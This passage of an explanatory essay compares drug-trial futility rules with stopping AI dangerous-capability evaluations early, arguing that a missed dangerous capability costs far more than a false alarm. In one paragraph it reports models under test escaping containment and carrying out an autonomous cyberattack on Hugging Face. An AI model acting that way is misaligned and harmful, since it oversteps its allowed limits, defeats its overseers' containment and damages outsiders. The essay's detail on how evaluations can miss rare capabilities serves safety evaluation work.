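# Why the costs of error reverse when drug-trial futility rules are used to end dangerous capability evaluations

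## How futility rules work and what a capability evaluation decides

A futility rule lets researchers end a study early if continuing is unlikely to produce a positive result. Drug companies write such rules into large clinical trials. Partway through, a committee examines the results so far, and the company can stop the trial if the drug has done badly enough. This sometimes ends trials of drugs that work. Designers accept a limited number of those losses because a trial heading for failure ties up patients and money that another drug could use.

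People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face a similar decision. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Evaluators often try for days without seeing the ability. Further attempts take staff time and computing, so a rule for when to give up would be useful. Medical statisticians have spent decades working out such rules, but the rules depend on a judgement about which mistake is worse. The judgement that suits a drug trial can be wrong for an evaluation, because dropping a good drug loses a treatment, while wrongly clearing a dangerous model may release something that could be used as a weapon.

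### A trial and its two errors

In a two-arm trial, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two groups, called arms. One group takes the new drug, and the other takes a placebo or the standard treatment. At the end, the researchers compare the groups' average outcomes. Suppose the outcome is a symptom score, and the company hopes the drug improves it by 10 points more than the placebo does.

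A trial of a useless drug will still show some difference between the arms, because chance will put slightly healthier patients in one of them. Researchers therefore start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the drug has no effect, and work out how surprising the observed difference would be under that assumption. They usually measure this with the z-value, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. For a useless drug, z is usually near zero and exceeds 1.96 only 2.5% of the time, so researchers using a one-sided 2.5% significance level count a drug as effective if the final z is above 1.96.

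A false positive, or Type I error, is a finding that a useless drug works. A false negative is a failure to find the effect of a drug that does work. Power is the chance that the trial succeeds when the drug works as well as its designers hoped, so a trial with 90% power has a 10% false negative rate for such a drug. Designers increase power by enrolling more patients. To get 90% power for a 10-point effect, they enrol enough people to bring the standard error down to about 3.1 points. The final z for a drug that works as hoped then averages 3.24, but chance puts it below the required 1.96 in one trial out of ten. The drug has to show an advantage of about 6 points to pass.

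The permitted false negative rate, 10%, is four times the permitted false positive rate, 2.5%. Regulators care more about false positives. Drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its draft guideline on trials that may change course partway, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), treats control of false positive conclusions as essential to regulatory decisions. For false negatives, its only recommendation is that designers check whether the trial has adequate power.

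### Looks and boundaries

Patients join a trial over months or years, so the evidence arrives gradually. At planned points called looks, someone compares z, which measures the evidence so far, with boundaries at which the trial may stop and reach a conclusion. If z is above the upper boundary, called the efficacy boundary, the evidence is already strong enough to conclude that the drug works. A z below the lower boundary, called the futility boundary, suggests that the trial will probably fail.

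An independent committee normally reviews the interim results, while the company and the doctors treating the patients do not see them. ICH's reason is that investigators who hear of a weak interim result may take it as reliable evidence that the drug does nothing. Enrolment then slows, patients drop out, and the final result becomes hard to interpret.

Each extra look changes the error rates. Suppose the committee tested the drug against 1.96 halfway through and again at the end, and declared success if it passed either time. A useless drug could then pass by luck at either look, which would raise its chance of passing from 2.5% to about 4%. Designers prevent this by setting the early efficacy boundary well above 1.96. A futility look raises the chance of rejecting a working drug, because the trial may stop early on results that are poor by chance.

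An effective drug often looks weak by chance halfway through a trial. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) uses the same trial as above, with 90% power to detect an effect of 10 units. When half the data are in, the 95% confidence interval around the estimated effect is about 17 units wide. If the estimate at that point is 5 units, the interval runs from −3.5 to 13.5. That range includes both zero and the full effect the company hoped for, so the committee cannot tell from this result whether the drug is useless or good.

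### Conditional power

Committees often use conditional power to forecast a study's final result from its interim data. Conditional power is the chance that the finished study will succeed, given the data so far and an assumed effect for the rest. The choice of assumed effect matters a good deal. It might be the effect the designers hoped for or the effect observed so far. When it is the observed effect, statisticians call the result conditional power under the current trend.

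The formula for the current trend is short. Write t for the fraction of the planned data already in hand and z for the z-value at the look. Z-values grow with the square root of the amount of data, so if the effect seen so far continues, the final z-value will average z/√t. Chance in the remaining data will scatter the final value around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − t). The trial succeeds if the final value exceeds 1.96, which gives

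CP = Φ( (z/√t − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x.

Suppose the trial with 90% power and one-sided 2.5% significance has one interim look, halfway through (t = 0.5), and stops if conditional power (CP) is below 20%. Setting CP to 20% and solving for z gives a boundary of about 0.965. As a check, dividing 0.965 by √0.5 gives a projected final value of 1.365. That is 0.595 short of 1.96, or 0.84 standard deviations of the remaining scatter, and a bell curve has 20% of its area more than 0.84 standard deviations above its mean.

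For a useless drug, the halfway z-value averages zero and falls below the 0.97 boundary about 83% of the time. The rule therefore ends most trials of useless drugs at half the cost of a full trial. For a drug that works as hoped, the halfway z-value averages 2.29 but still falls below 0.97 about 9.2% of the time. Gallo and Roychoudhury, two statisticians with industry backgrounds, report the same 9.2% for this design. They describe the boundary as aggressive and would not often recommend it.

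At the halfway look, a z of 0.97 corresponds to an observed advantage over placebo of about 4.2 points on the symptom scale. The rule therefore stops trials in which the drug is ahead by two fifths of what the company hoped for. Gallo and Roychoudhury object that sensible futility boundaries usually correspond to poor interim results, and that very early in a trial they may even require patients on placebo to be doing better than those on the drug.

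If the company ignored the boundary and ran to the end the 9.2% of trials that cross it, about half would fail anyway. The rule therefore lowers power by less than 9.2 points, from 90% to about 85%, and raises the false negative rate from 10% to about 15%.

The 20% figure assumes that the drug's true effect matches the current trend. Under the other common assumption, that the drug is worth 10 points and had weak first-half results by chance, conditional power at the same boundary is about 69%. Gallo and Roychoudhury warn against taking either number as the chance of success, since nobody knows the true effect. The 10 points the designers hoped for looks optimistic once the early data are weak, and the current trend could easily be off by several points. Some statisticians prefer a predictive probability, which averages conditional power over many possible effects and gives more weight to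 those that fit the data so far. This better reflects the uncertainty about the drug's effect, though much of the average comes from effects far better or far worse than the true one.

### Spending the false negative rate

Another way to place a futility boundary is error spending, which divides a total permitted error rate among successive looks. It is called alpha spending when applied to false positives and beta spending when applied to false negatives, after the Greek letters for the two rates.

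Suppose the designers permit a total false negative rate of 10% and allocate a quarter of it, 2.5%, to the halfway look, leaving 7.5% for the final analysis. They then find the z-value that the halfway result would fall below only 2.5% of the time if the drug worked as hoped. In the running example this is about 0.33, an observed advantage of roughly 1.5 points. Because the early look slightly reduces power, the designers enrol slightly more patients to keep the total at 10%.

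| | Stop if conditional power is below 20% | Spend 2.5% of false negatives at the look |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at the halfway look (z) | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Observed advantage at the boundary | 4.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Trials of useless drugs that stop | 83% | 63% |
| Trials of drugs working as hoped that stop | 9.2% | 2.5% |

The cautious boundary lets another 20 in every 100 useless drugs run to the end, but it stops only about a quarter as many good ones. Which column is better depends on the company. One with a long queue of promising drugs might reasonably choose the left column, while one with the only candidate for a fatal disease would be foolish to. Gallo and Roychoudhury argue more generally that no single criterion fits every trial and that designers have to weigh the two kinds of error against each trial's practical realities.

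Beta spending makes that weighing explicit. Under the conditional power rule, a designer picks 20% because it sounds low and discovers the 9.2% afterwards, if at all. Beta spending requires the designer to state at the start how many good drugs the early look may reject. Anyone who uses a futility rule in a field where errors have different consequences will have to choose that number first.

### Binding and non-binding boundaries

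A committee that finds a trial below its futility boundary may still have reasons to continue. For example, the early patients may have been sicker than the later ones, or a secondary measure may be improving while the main one lags. Gallo and Roychoudhury list several such reasons and add that the committee need not commit to finishing the trial, since it can look again when the data are more mature. Whether continuing would damage the trial's statistics depends on whether the boundary is binding.

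A futility boundary is binding if the committee must obey it for the stated error rates to hold, and non-binding if the committee may override it without raising the false positive rate above its stated level. Which kind it is depends on whether the designers relied on the small reduction in false positives that futility stopping produces. Occasionally a useless drug does badly in the first half of a trial, has a lucky second half, and finishes above the final threshold of 1.96. If the committee always stops trials that fall below the halfway boundary of 0.97, these recoveries can't happen, and the false positive rate falls from 2.5% to about 2.05%.

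Designers can choose not to use that bonus and keep the final threshold at 1.96. Then, if the committee overrides the boundary, the false positive rate rises back to 2.5% at most. A futility boundary used this way is called non-binding.

Designers can instead use up this reduction in the false positive rate by lowering the final threshold from 1.96 to about 1.86, which brings the rate back to exactly 2.5% and makes it easier for a working drug to pass. Statisticians call this reclaiming the Type I error, and *Assessment of futility in clinical trials* (2006) discusses whether trial designers can or should do it. The lower threshold is fair only if the halfway boundary has already removed the weak trials. If the committee overrides the boundary, perhaps because of a hunch about sicker patients, a useless drug only has to clear 1.86, and its chance of passing is about 3.1%. If committees do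 this habitually, the real false positive rate is higher than the advertised 2.5%.

ICH recommends non-binding futility rules because committees need to be able to depart from them. Its draft guideline notes that the decision to stop is usually not algorithmic and may draw on safety data or other measures of benefit. A company that departs from a binding rule can compromise the interpretation of its whole trial.

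The guideline does not appear to be final. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and a progress chart from Japan's drug regulator, PMDA (2026), still listed it as under consultation on 30 July 2026. The ICH Assembly met in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026. GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page reports that the Assembly adopted a guideline on stability testing, among other things, but does not mention E20. The passage on futility is therefore best read as a draft, though non-binding boundaries were already common practice when Gallo and Roychoudhury wrote in 2023.

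All of these rules are designed to limit the false positive rate. A committee can freely override a non-binding futility boundary because continuing the trial never raises that rate above the permitted 2.5%. An evaluator who is more worried about false negatives would have to work out again which boundary people can safely override.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation decides

AI developers and governments want to know whether a model has certain dangerous abilities before it is released to the public. Several developers have published safety policies built around capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards or hold the model back. One example is enough skill to give real help to someone with basic training who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers use the evaluation to decide whether the model has reached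 the threshold, and therefore whether they need to take these measures.

Evaluators cannot test a model by letting it attack a real power company, so they build stand-in tasks, such as a simulated company network with known weaknesses, and decide in advance what level of success would count as reaching the threshold. Then they run the model on the tasks, usually many times, because it may fail a task nine times and succeed on the tenth.

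How well a model performs depends heavily on how the evaluators set it up. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompting, tools, larger budgets, repeated attempts or fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training on examples of the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such evaluations on advanced models, and its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes several techniques. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a problem into parts, or give it a command line, a programming environment or internet access. They can generate many answers and keep the best, or place the model inside an agent scaffold, which is software that leads it through repeated cycles of acting and revising. They can also have several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

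According to AISI, research indicates that these elicitation methods can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Evaluators who only ask a plain question may therefore be measuring something like a considerably weaker model. Skilled attackers will go further than plain questions, so AISI treats underestimating a model's capabilities as the main danger. It also tries to match its methods to the people it is worried about, who differ in technical ability, knowledge of the field and access to computing.

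AISI acknowledges that elicitation is still partly a craft, and that the methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its protocol is meant to make elicitation more systematic. Under the protocol's checklist, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, find and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report negative results so that colleagues do not repeat failed attempts.

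In a hypothetical evaluation on the simulated network, the evaluators use plain prompts in the first week, and the model never gets in. They call this a null result, meaning an evaluation, or part of one, in which the capability did not appear. In the second week they add a command line, and the model finds a weak password but gets no further. In the third they build a scaffold, and the model stalls at the same place. Fine-tuning would take two more weeks and a lot of computing. The release date is close, and someone proposes stopping.

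That proposal is a futility rule, even if no one calls it that. The end of each week is an interim look, and the evidence so far suggests that more work is unlikely to produce a positive result. A trial statistician could try to estimate conditional power for the remaining two weeks, but the estimate would be less reliable than in a drug trial, where patients in the second half get the same drug as those in the first. The next step in an evaluation is often a different method, and weeks of failure with prompts may be weak evidence of what fine-tuning would do.

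### The same four outcomes, with different consequences

The null hypothesis of a trial is that the drug has no effect. In an evaluation, the corresponding hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability, meaning it falls short of the threshold. Each procedure can end in four ways.

| Truth and verdict | Drug trial | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and found | True positive: a working drug goes forward for approval | True positive: the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back |
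| Present, but missed | False negative: the company abandons a working drug, and patients go without it | **False absence**: the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs |
| Absent, but "found" | False positive: patients may take a drug that does nothing for them | **False alarm**: the developer restricts or delays a model that poses no such danger |
| Absent, and not found | True negative: the company drops a useless drug | True negative: the developer releases a model that lacks the capability |

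A false absence is a false negative, the verdict that a capability is absent when the model has it, and a false alarm is a false positive, the verdict that a capability is present when the model lacks it. Stopping early for futility can produce only the outcomes in the second and fourth rows, because a study that stops this way never reports a positive finding.

Drug trials and capability evaluations differ in what happens after they are stopped. A company can end a trial for futility without believing that the drug is useless. It has decided that finding out is no longer worth continuing the trial, and the drug remains unapproved and off the market, as it was before. This default is cautious, and a mistaken stop leaves patients with the treatments they already had.

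An evaluation that ends early has no neutral outcome if the developer will release the model unless someone finds a problem. The evaluators may write only that they did not observe the capability, but the developer still has to decide whether to use the safeguards. If it leaves them off, it has treated the early stop as a finding that the capability is absent. A developer could avoid this by keeping the safeguards on whenever an evaluation is unfinished, which would make an early stop about as harmless as it is in medicine. But then the evaluators would gain little by stopping early, because stopping would no longer clear the model.

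Suppose evaluators used the 20% rule from the worked example on 100 models that all had the dangerous capability at the strength the test was built to detect. They would wrongly declare it absent in about nine models at the halfway look, and in about 15 in total by the end of testing. These figures assume, unrealistically, that elicitation produces evidence as regular as a trial's.

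## The case for stopping early to save resources

Supporters of early stopping are willing to miss some effects because a study that continues after its answer is nearly clear takes money, time and volunteers from other studies. This argument is largely accepted in medicine, and some people who evaluate AI models now make it too.

### Why trials tolerate missed effects

Patients in a trial of a failing drug risk side effects and get nothing in return. *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility* (Ellenberg and Shaw, 2022) describes ACTIV-4b, a trial that gave anti-clotting drugs, which increase the risk of bleeding, to people with Covid-19 who were not in hospital. After 558 people had joined, the trial's monitoring board found that only three had had a clot. The board recommended stopping because clots were so rare that the trial could never have shown a benefit, and the drugs were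 not worth the bleeding risk.

Boards sometimes recommend stopping a trial that still has a fair chance of success. In another of Ellenberg and Shaw's examples, researchers gave methotrexate, an anti-inflammatory drug, to people at high risk of heart attacks. When the board recommended stopping, the trial still had a 28% chance of success if the drug worked as well as the trial's designers had hoped. But similar drugs had recently shown much smaller effects, and methotrexate was not even reducing inflammation.

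Stopping also frees money, which *Assessment of futility in clinical trials* suggests spending on more promising research. *Stopping clinical trials early for futility* estimates the savings by applying futility rules to completed trials. At the halfway point, the rules could have stopped four of the five trials that eventually showed no benefit. In three of those four, stopping would have saved 4 to 40 months and £44,000 to £385,000. However, the rules could also have stopped trials of effective treatments at some point.

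Early stopping can even increase the number of good drugs a company finds. Suppose a company can pay for 100 full trials and has a long queue of candidates, one in ten of which works. Without a futility rule, it tests 100 drugs, ten of them good, and at 90% power it finds nine. The 20% conditional power rule from the earlier example stops 83% of useless drugs and 9.2% of good ones at the halfway point. The average trial then costs about 62% as much, so the same money pays for about 161 trials. The rule lowers each good drug's chance of being found from 90% to 85%, but about 16 of the 161 drugs work, so the company finds nearly 14. The company gains only if it has other candidates to spend the savings on.

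The company that sets a futility rule also bears much of the loss when the rule wrongly stops a trial. It has paid for half a trial and given up the drug's future sales, so it has a strong reason to choose the boundary carefully. Regulators can largely leave that choice to the company because futility stops do not raise the false positive rate. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* notes that the belief that they do is a common misconception.

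A well-chosen rule reduces power only slightly. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) considers a trial with 90% power that stops whenever its chance of success, calculated as if the drug were as good as the designers hoped, falls to 20%. Even if the committee checks continuously, power falls only to 87.5%. The rule in the earlier example reduces power more because it uses a chance of success based on the weaker effect seen so far.

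### "Optimal" boundaries and the costs they count

Schüler, Kieser and Rauch (2017), in *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints*, propose a way to choose a futility boundary. Designers first limit how much power the trial may lose to the futility rule and how often the rule may stop a trial of a treatment that works as hoped. Of the many boundaries that satisfy both limits, the "optimal" one stops the most trials of treatments with little or no effect.

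*Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* (Li, Herrmann and Rauch, 2020) applies the idea to a trial comparing two operations for chronic pancreatitis. The trial's designers hoped the new operation would improve patients' scores by 10 points on a 100-point quality-of-life scale. The table shows a version with 188 patients and one interim look at the data halfway through. The paper gives the boundaries as p-values, and the third column shows the equivalent point differences.

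| Limit on lost power | Limit on wrong stops | Stop if the new operation's lead is below | Useless operations stopped | Good operations stopped | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 points | 54% | 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 3.2 points | 78% | 5% | 89% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.6 points | 87% | 10% | 85% |
| None set | None set | 0 points | 50% | 1% | 90% |

The last row shows the common practice of stopping if the new treatment is behind at the halfway look. Compared with that practice, the 5% limits prevent another 28 in every 100 useless operations and reduce power by about one percentage point. That loss of power is worth accepting for a designer who wants to save money.

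The method counts patients, time and lost statistical power. Li and colleagues describe a wrong stop as a waste of resources, because the money already spent on the trial has bought nothing. The harm from a missed treatment after the trial ends enters the calculation only through the limits the designer sets at the start. Li and colleagues concede that those limits are somewhat arbitrary and advise designers to try several.

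A limit on errors implies a penalty for them. *Interim monitoring of clinical trials* explains how to find the boundaries that need the fewest patients on average while keeping both error rates within set limits. The method replaces the limits with a penalty for each kind of error and minimises the total penalty. A designer who chooses a 5% limit has therefore implicitly set a penalty for missing a good treatment, often without calculating it. A higher penalty would give a different boundary.

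### Carrying the argument over to AI models

AI evaluations can be very large. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each. Asking each question five times takes a million runs per model. *Optimal stopping*, an article from AISI, where Pilditch works, adds that developers are releasing models faster, which leaves evaluators less time for each one.

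Much of this testing is redundant if the aim is to find a model's average score. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on more efficient ways to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They cite evidence that fewer than 20% of the questions in some widely used benchmarks can give nearly the same result as the full set, but warn that no single fraction is safe to remove from every benchmark.

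Researchers at IBM have applied statistical methods from clinical trials to AI evaluation. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) test a model on batches of questions and check the results after each batch, correcting for the repeated looks. Their stopping rules include futility and one they call diminishing returns, which ends the evaluation when more questions would barely improve the precision of the score. Other rules end it when the score is precise enough, or when it is clearly above or below a threshold.

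One test of the method used recorded answers from 206 models that can interpret images. Users who wanted a score accurate to within 2.5 points could skip 80% of the questions. The diminishing-returns rule skipped 44%, and asking those questions too would have improved the precision by only another 0.132 points.

Arviv and colleagues took the questions from six general-purpose benchmarks:

- MMStar, which tests visual understanding and reasoning
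- MMMU, a set of college-level questions in subjects from art to engineering
- OCRBench, on reading text in images
- AI2D, on interpreting diagrams
- HallusionBench, which tests whether visual illusions mislead a model
- MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions about images

None of them tests for a dangerous capability. A model that scores 61 instead of 63 on reading diagrams is only slightly worse at it, so an error of that size rarely matters much.

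One of their experiments resembles a drug trial. A company will replace its current model only if a new one scores at least 2 points higher, and it stops testing once an improvement of that size is either established or unlikely. Over 100 random pairs of models, testing used 63% of the questions on average. As in medicine, a mistaken futility stop would only leave the company with what it already had.

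Evaluators who are short of money will cut their tests somewhere, and without a stopping rule they have to guess where. Arviv and colleagues compared their method with a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, which they considered a reasonable guess. Across 1,000 pairs of models, the fixed sample could reliably tell the better model from the worse in 55% of pairs, and their method could in 76%. Their method used more questions when two models were close and fewer when the gap was wide.

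### How optstop decides when to stop

AISI's tool for early stopping is optstop, a free software package that Pilditch developed. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks and a maximum number of attempts at each. As results come in, optstop estimates the model's average success rate and calculates a credible interval around it, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability (97% by default) if the underlying statistical model is right.

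Optstop uses the width of that interval to decide whether to continue:

1. It runs a batch of attempts and updates the interval for each task and for the whole group of tasks. The group estimate allows some tasks to be harder than others.
2. If the interval for a single task is narrow enough, it stops repeating that task.
3. If the interval for the group is narrow enough, it stops the whole group, including any tasks it has not yet tried. In the main experiment, "narrow enough" meant less than 5 percentage points wide, or about 2.5 points either side of the estimate.
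4. If the interval is still too wide, it checks whether the width has stopped shrinking. It fits a straight line through the recent widths and stops if the line is almost flat and not getting steeper. Pilditch calls this the stabilisation rule.
5. If neither rule applies, testing continues until the planned attempts run out.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high performance. The three pass-or-fail settings used hard mathematics problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of the time, a science benchmark that GPT-4o got about half right, and a general knowledge benchmark on which GPT-4o scored about 83%. The other six settings used a writing benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with answers limited to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Graders scored the writing either in whole points from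 0 to 10 or on a continuous scale.

Each setting had 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, except for one setting where two tasks failed to load. Pilditch ran every attempt and recorded where optstop would have stopped, to compare the early score with the full one. Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

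These results are good evidence that optstop can estimate an average using fewer resources. They provide little evidence about the stabilisation rule, which would not have stopped any of the nine tests at its default settings. Pilditch checked that rule separately on simulated data, with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default.

### The safeguard for rare successes

When a model almost always fails, a long run of failures quickly narrows optstop's interval, so the tool may stop before the model has had much chance to succeed. AISI calls stopping "most dangerous" in these cases because the purpose of the test may be to detect a single rare success.

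Optstop therefore applies a safeguard when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point instead of 5. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

The main experiment never triggered the safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, so the savings of 57% to 97% all come from tests in which the model succeeded fairly often.

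Pilditch tested the safeguard in a separate simulation, again with up to 2,000 attempts. In the hardest case, the simulated model had a nominal success rate of 1% and succeeded in 13 of the 2,000 attempts, or 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the success rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. If the 13 successes fell at random among the 2,000 attempts, the first 120 would contain none about 45% of the time, while the first 910 would almost certainly contain at least one.

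In this simulation, Pilditch set the safeguard to switch on when the estimated success rate was below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. The unprotected run stopped with an estimate of 2.7%. If optstop uses that same estimate, the default safeguard might not have switched on in time to prevent the early stop. Evaluators looking for rare successes could raise the threshold to 10%.

### What a precise average leaves out

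Even a working safeguard only makes the estimate of an average more precise. Suppose optstop stops with an interval from 0 to 1%, and the true success rate is 0.5%. That estimate is accurate enough for almost any ranking of models. But an attacker who can check whether each attempt worked needs only one success, and at that rate the chance of at least one is 39% in 100 independent attempts and 92% in 500.

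An average can also hide a task that the model does well. If a model fails 199 tasks and always succeeds at the remaining one, its average is 0.5%, and that one task might be the dangerous one. Optstop can end the evaluation before the model attempts that task. In the setting with the greatest saving, it would have stopped after 54 attempts, each on a different task, leaving 146 of the 200 tasks untried. The score barely changed because the attempted tasks were representative of the rest, but an evaluator looking for a single dangerous skill would have reason to worry about the untried ones.

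Optstop also cannot show that a success rate is zero. For pass-or-fail tasks, its statistical model does not allow the rate on any task to fall below 0.25%. When Pilditch simulated models whose true rate was zero, none of the 94% intervals contained zero. This error is on the cautious side, since the tool slightly overestimates a model that never succeeds, but it would have trouble telling that model from one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

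*Clinical trials with interim analyses* points out that a trial may be futile because it was poorly designed, so the treatment could still work. Ortega-Villa and colleagues recommend stopping only after asking whether a null result is likely and whether it would mean anything. In an evaluation, a week of failed prompts may show that a null result is likely without showing that it would mean much.

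Ellenberg and Shaw also think that some trials should not stop for futility. Their main example is the Women's Health Initiative, which tested whether hormone therapy protected women's hearts after menopause. Millions of women were already taking the hormones, and most gynaecologists believed in the benefit. An early report that the benefit looked unlikely might not have changed what anyone did, so the researchers needed stronger evidence that there was none. A dangerous capability evaluation is more like this trial than like a company's test of a new drug, because its null result has to be strong enough to justify a release.

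### Spending the savings on dangerous tasks

Defenders of early stopping can reply that evaluators should use the savings to look harder for dangerous abilities. Pilditch recommends using the saved computing power to study rare events and tasks at the edge of a model's ability. AISI also found that evaluations with fixed budgets can underestimate what models can do.

Stopping early on ordinary tasks could make an evaluator much more likely to detect a dangerous capability. Suppose an evaluator plans 2,000 attempts at each of ten tasks, one of which is dangerous, and the model succeeds at the dangerous task once in every 5,000 attempts on average. Under this plan, the evaluator has a 33% chance of seeing a success on the dangerous task. If early stopping saves 81% of the attempts on the nine ordinary tasks, the evaluator can make about 14,600 more attempts at the dangerous one, which raises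 that chance to 96%.

This is a good argument for stopping early on ordinary tasks. On the dangerous task, it favors testing for longer, so it does not justify stopping there after three weeks of failure. It also assumes that all attempts use the same resources. According to AISI, some evaluations of the most advanced models now use hundreds of millions of tokens, and the tokens saved on short writing exercises would cover very little of that. Pilditch measured how many attempts optstop saves, but did not test whether using them elsewhere helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss.

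## The case that a false verdict of absence is the costly error

If evaluators wrongly conclude that a dangerous capability is absent, the model may be released without safeguards and could do harm that far outweighs the resources saved by ending testing a few weeks early. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that when evaluators cannot detect a capability before release, companies make worse decisions about releasing the model.

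Medical researchers weigh errors in a similar way when they look for harm instead of benefit. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* cites screening for the side effects of cancer drugs as a case where one error may clearly be more serious than the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that early drug approvals relied on the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, then led to stricter trials.

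### Who pays for a mistake

Unlike a drug company that wrongly stops a trial, an AI developer that wrongly clears a model passes much of the loss on to others. It may face lawsuits and lose customers, but a cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly harm people outside the company. A false alarm mostly burdens the developer and its customers, through delays and extra safeguards. A developer that sets its own stopping rule therefore has an incentive to stop too early.

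An incident in July 2026 shows how testing AI models can harm outsiders. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, report that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack while it was still testing them. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* concluded that events inside companies like OpenAI now affect everyone outside. The cause was a failure to contain models under test rather than a false verdict of absence, but the damage still fell on another company.

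The same split affects how long evaluators get. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, they could design tests for the particular model, fix broken ones and run them again. But the extra time would also occupy the developer's staff and might delay the release, so the developer bears the burden while much of the benefit goes to other people.

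### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A developer can usually correct a false alarm. If further testing shows that the model is harmless, the developer removes the restrictions and has lost some time and money. Whether it can correct a false verdict of absence depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

If the weights stay on the developer's own servers, the developer can prevent further harm by adding safeguards for every user at once or withdrawing the model, though it cannot reverse harm already done. It loses that control once it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but determined ones can still find copies that others have saved or reposted. They can also remove the safeguards with a little further training. *Toward a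 Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before such a release matters more because the release is irreversible.

Thieves could create the same problem with a model that the developer never meant to publish. They could remove its safeguards and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. If the developer bases its security for the weights on the evaluators' findings, a false verdict of absence could make theft easier.

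### Danger that appears after the verdict

Drug developers tolerate some errors because a later study will catch them. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers can accept a false positive rate of 10% or more in a phase 2 trial, a mid-sized study, because larger trials have to confirm the result before doctors change what they prescribe. There may be no later trial to catch a false negative, because the company may abandon the drug.

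In an AI evaluation, the developer is likely to recheck a false alarm because it blocks a release. Few people have a similar reason to recheck a null result, so a missed capability may go unnoticed until an outsider finds it.

A false verdict of absence could lead to harm years after the evaluation. Suppose evaluators use the best methods available and find no sign that a model can break into a power company's network. The developer protects the weights with ordinary security, and a hostile government steals them. Two years later, better scaffolds and cheaper computing let the thieves do what the evaluators could not. The evaluators may have reported their results honestly and competently, but their verdict was still false, because the thieves are using the same weights.

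McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a model's apparent ability depends on one part of elicitation, the computing budget. They tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. They gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit many answers to the same problem. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average score by about 12 percentage points. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per attempt. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

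The effect of extra tokens varies a lot between tasks. They raised scores by only about 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark and on a medical one. But the curves had not levelled off for hacking, which is one of the abilities that evaluators worry about most. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may lead evaluators to underestimate this year's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that most AI risk evaluations lean towards underestimating worst-case risks.

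This argument is strongest for published or stolen weights, which other people can keep probing for as long as they like. It is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can retest it as methods improve and may notice attackers who need thousands of attempts to find a better method.

### How strong a null result has to be

Kaur turns the difference in costs into a rule for when to declare a capability absent. The loss ratio, L, is the cost of a false absence divided by the cost of a false alarm. Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything the evaluators have seen, and count the cost of a false alarm as 1. Declaring the capability absent then has an expected cost of P × L, and declaring it present has an expected cost of 1 − P. Absence is the cheaper verdict only if

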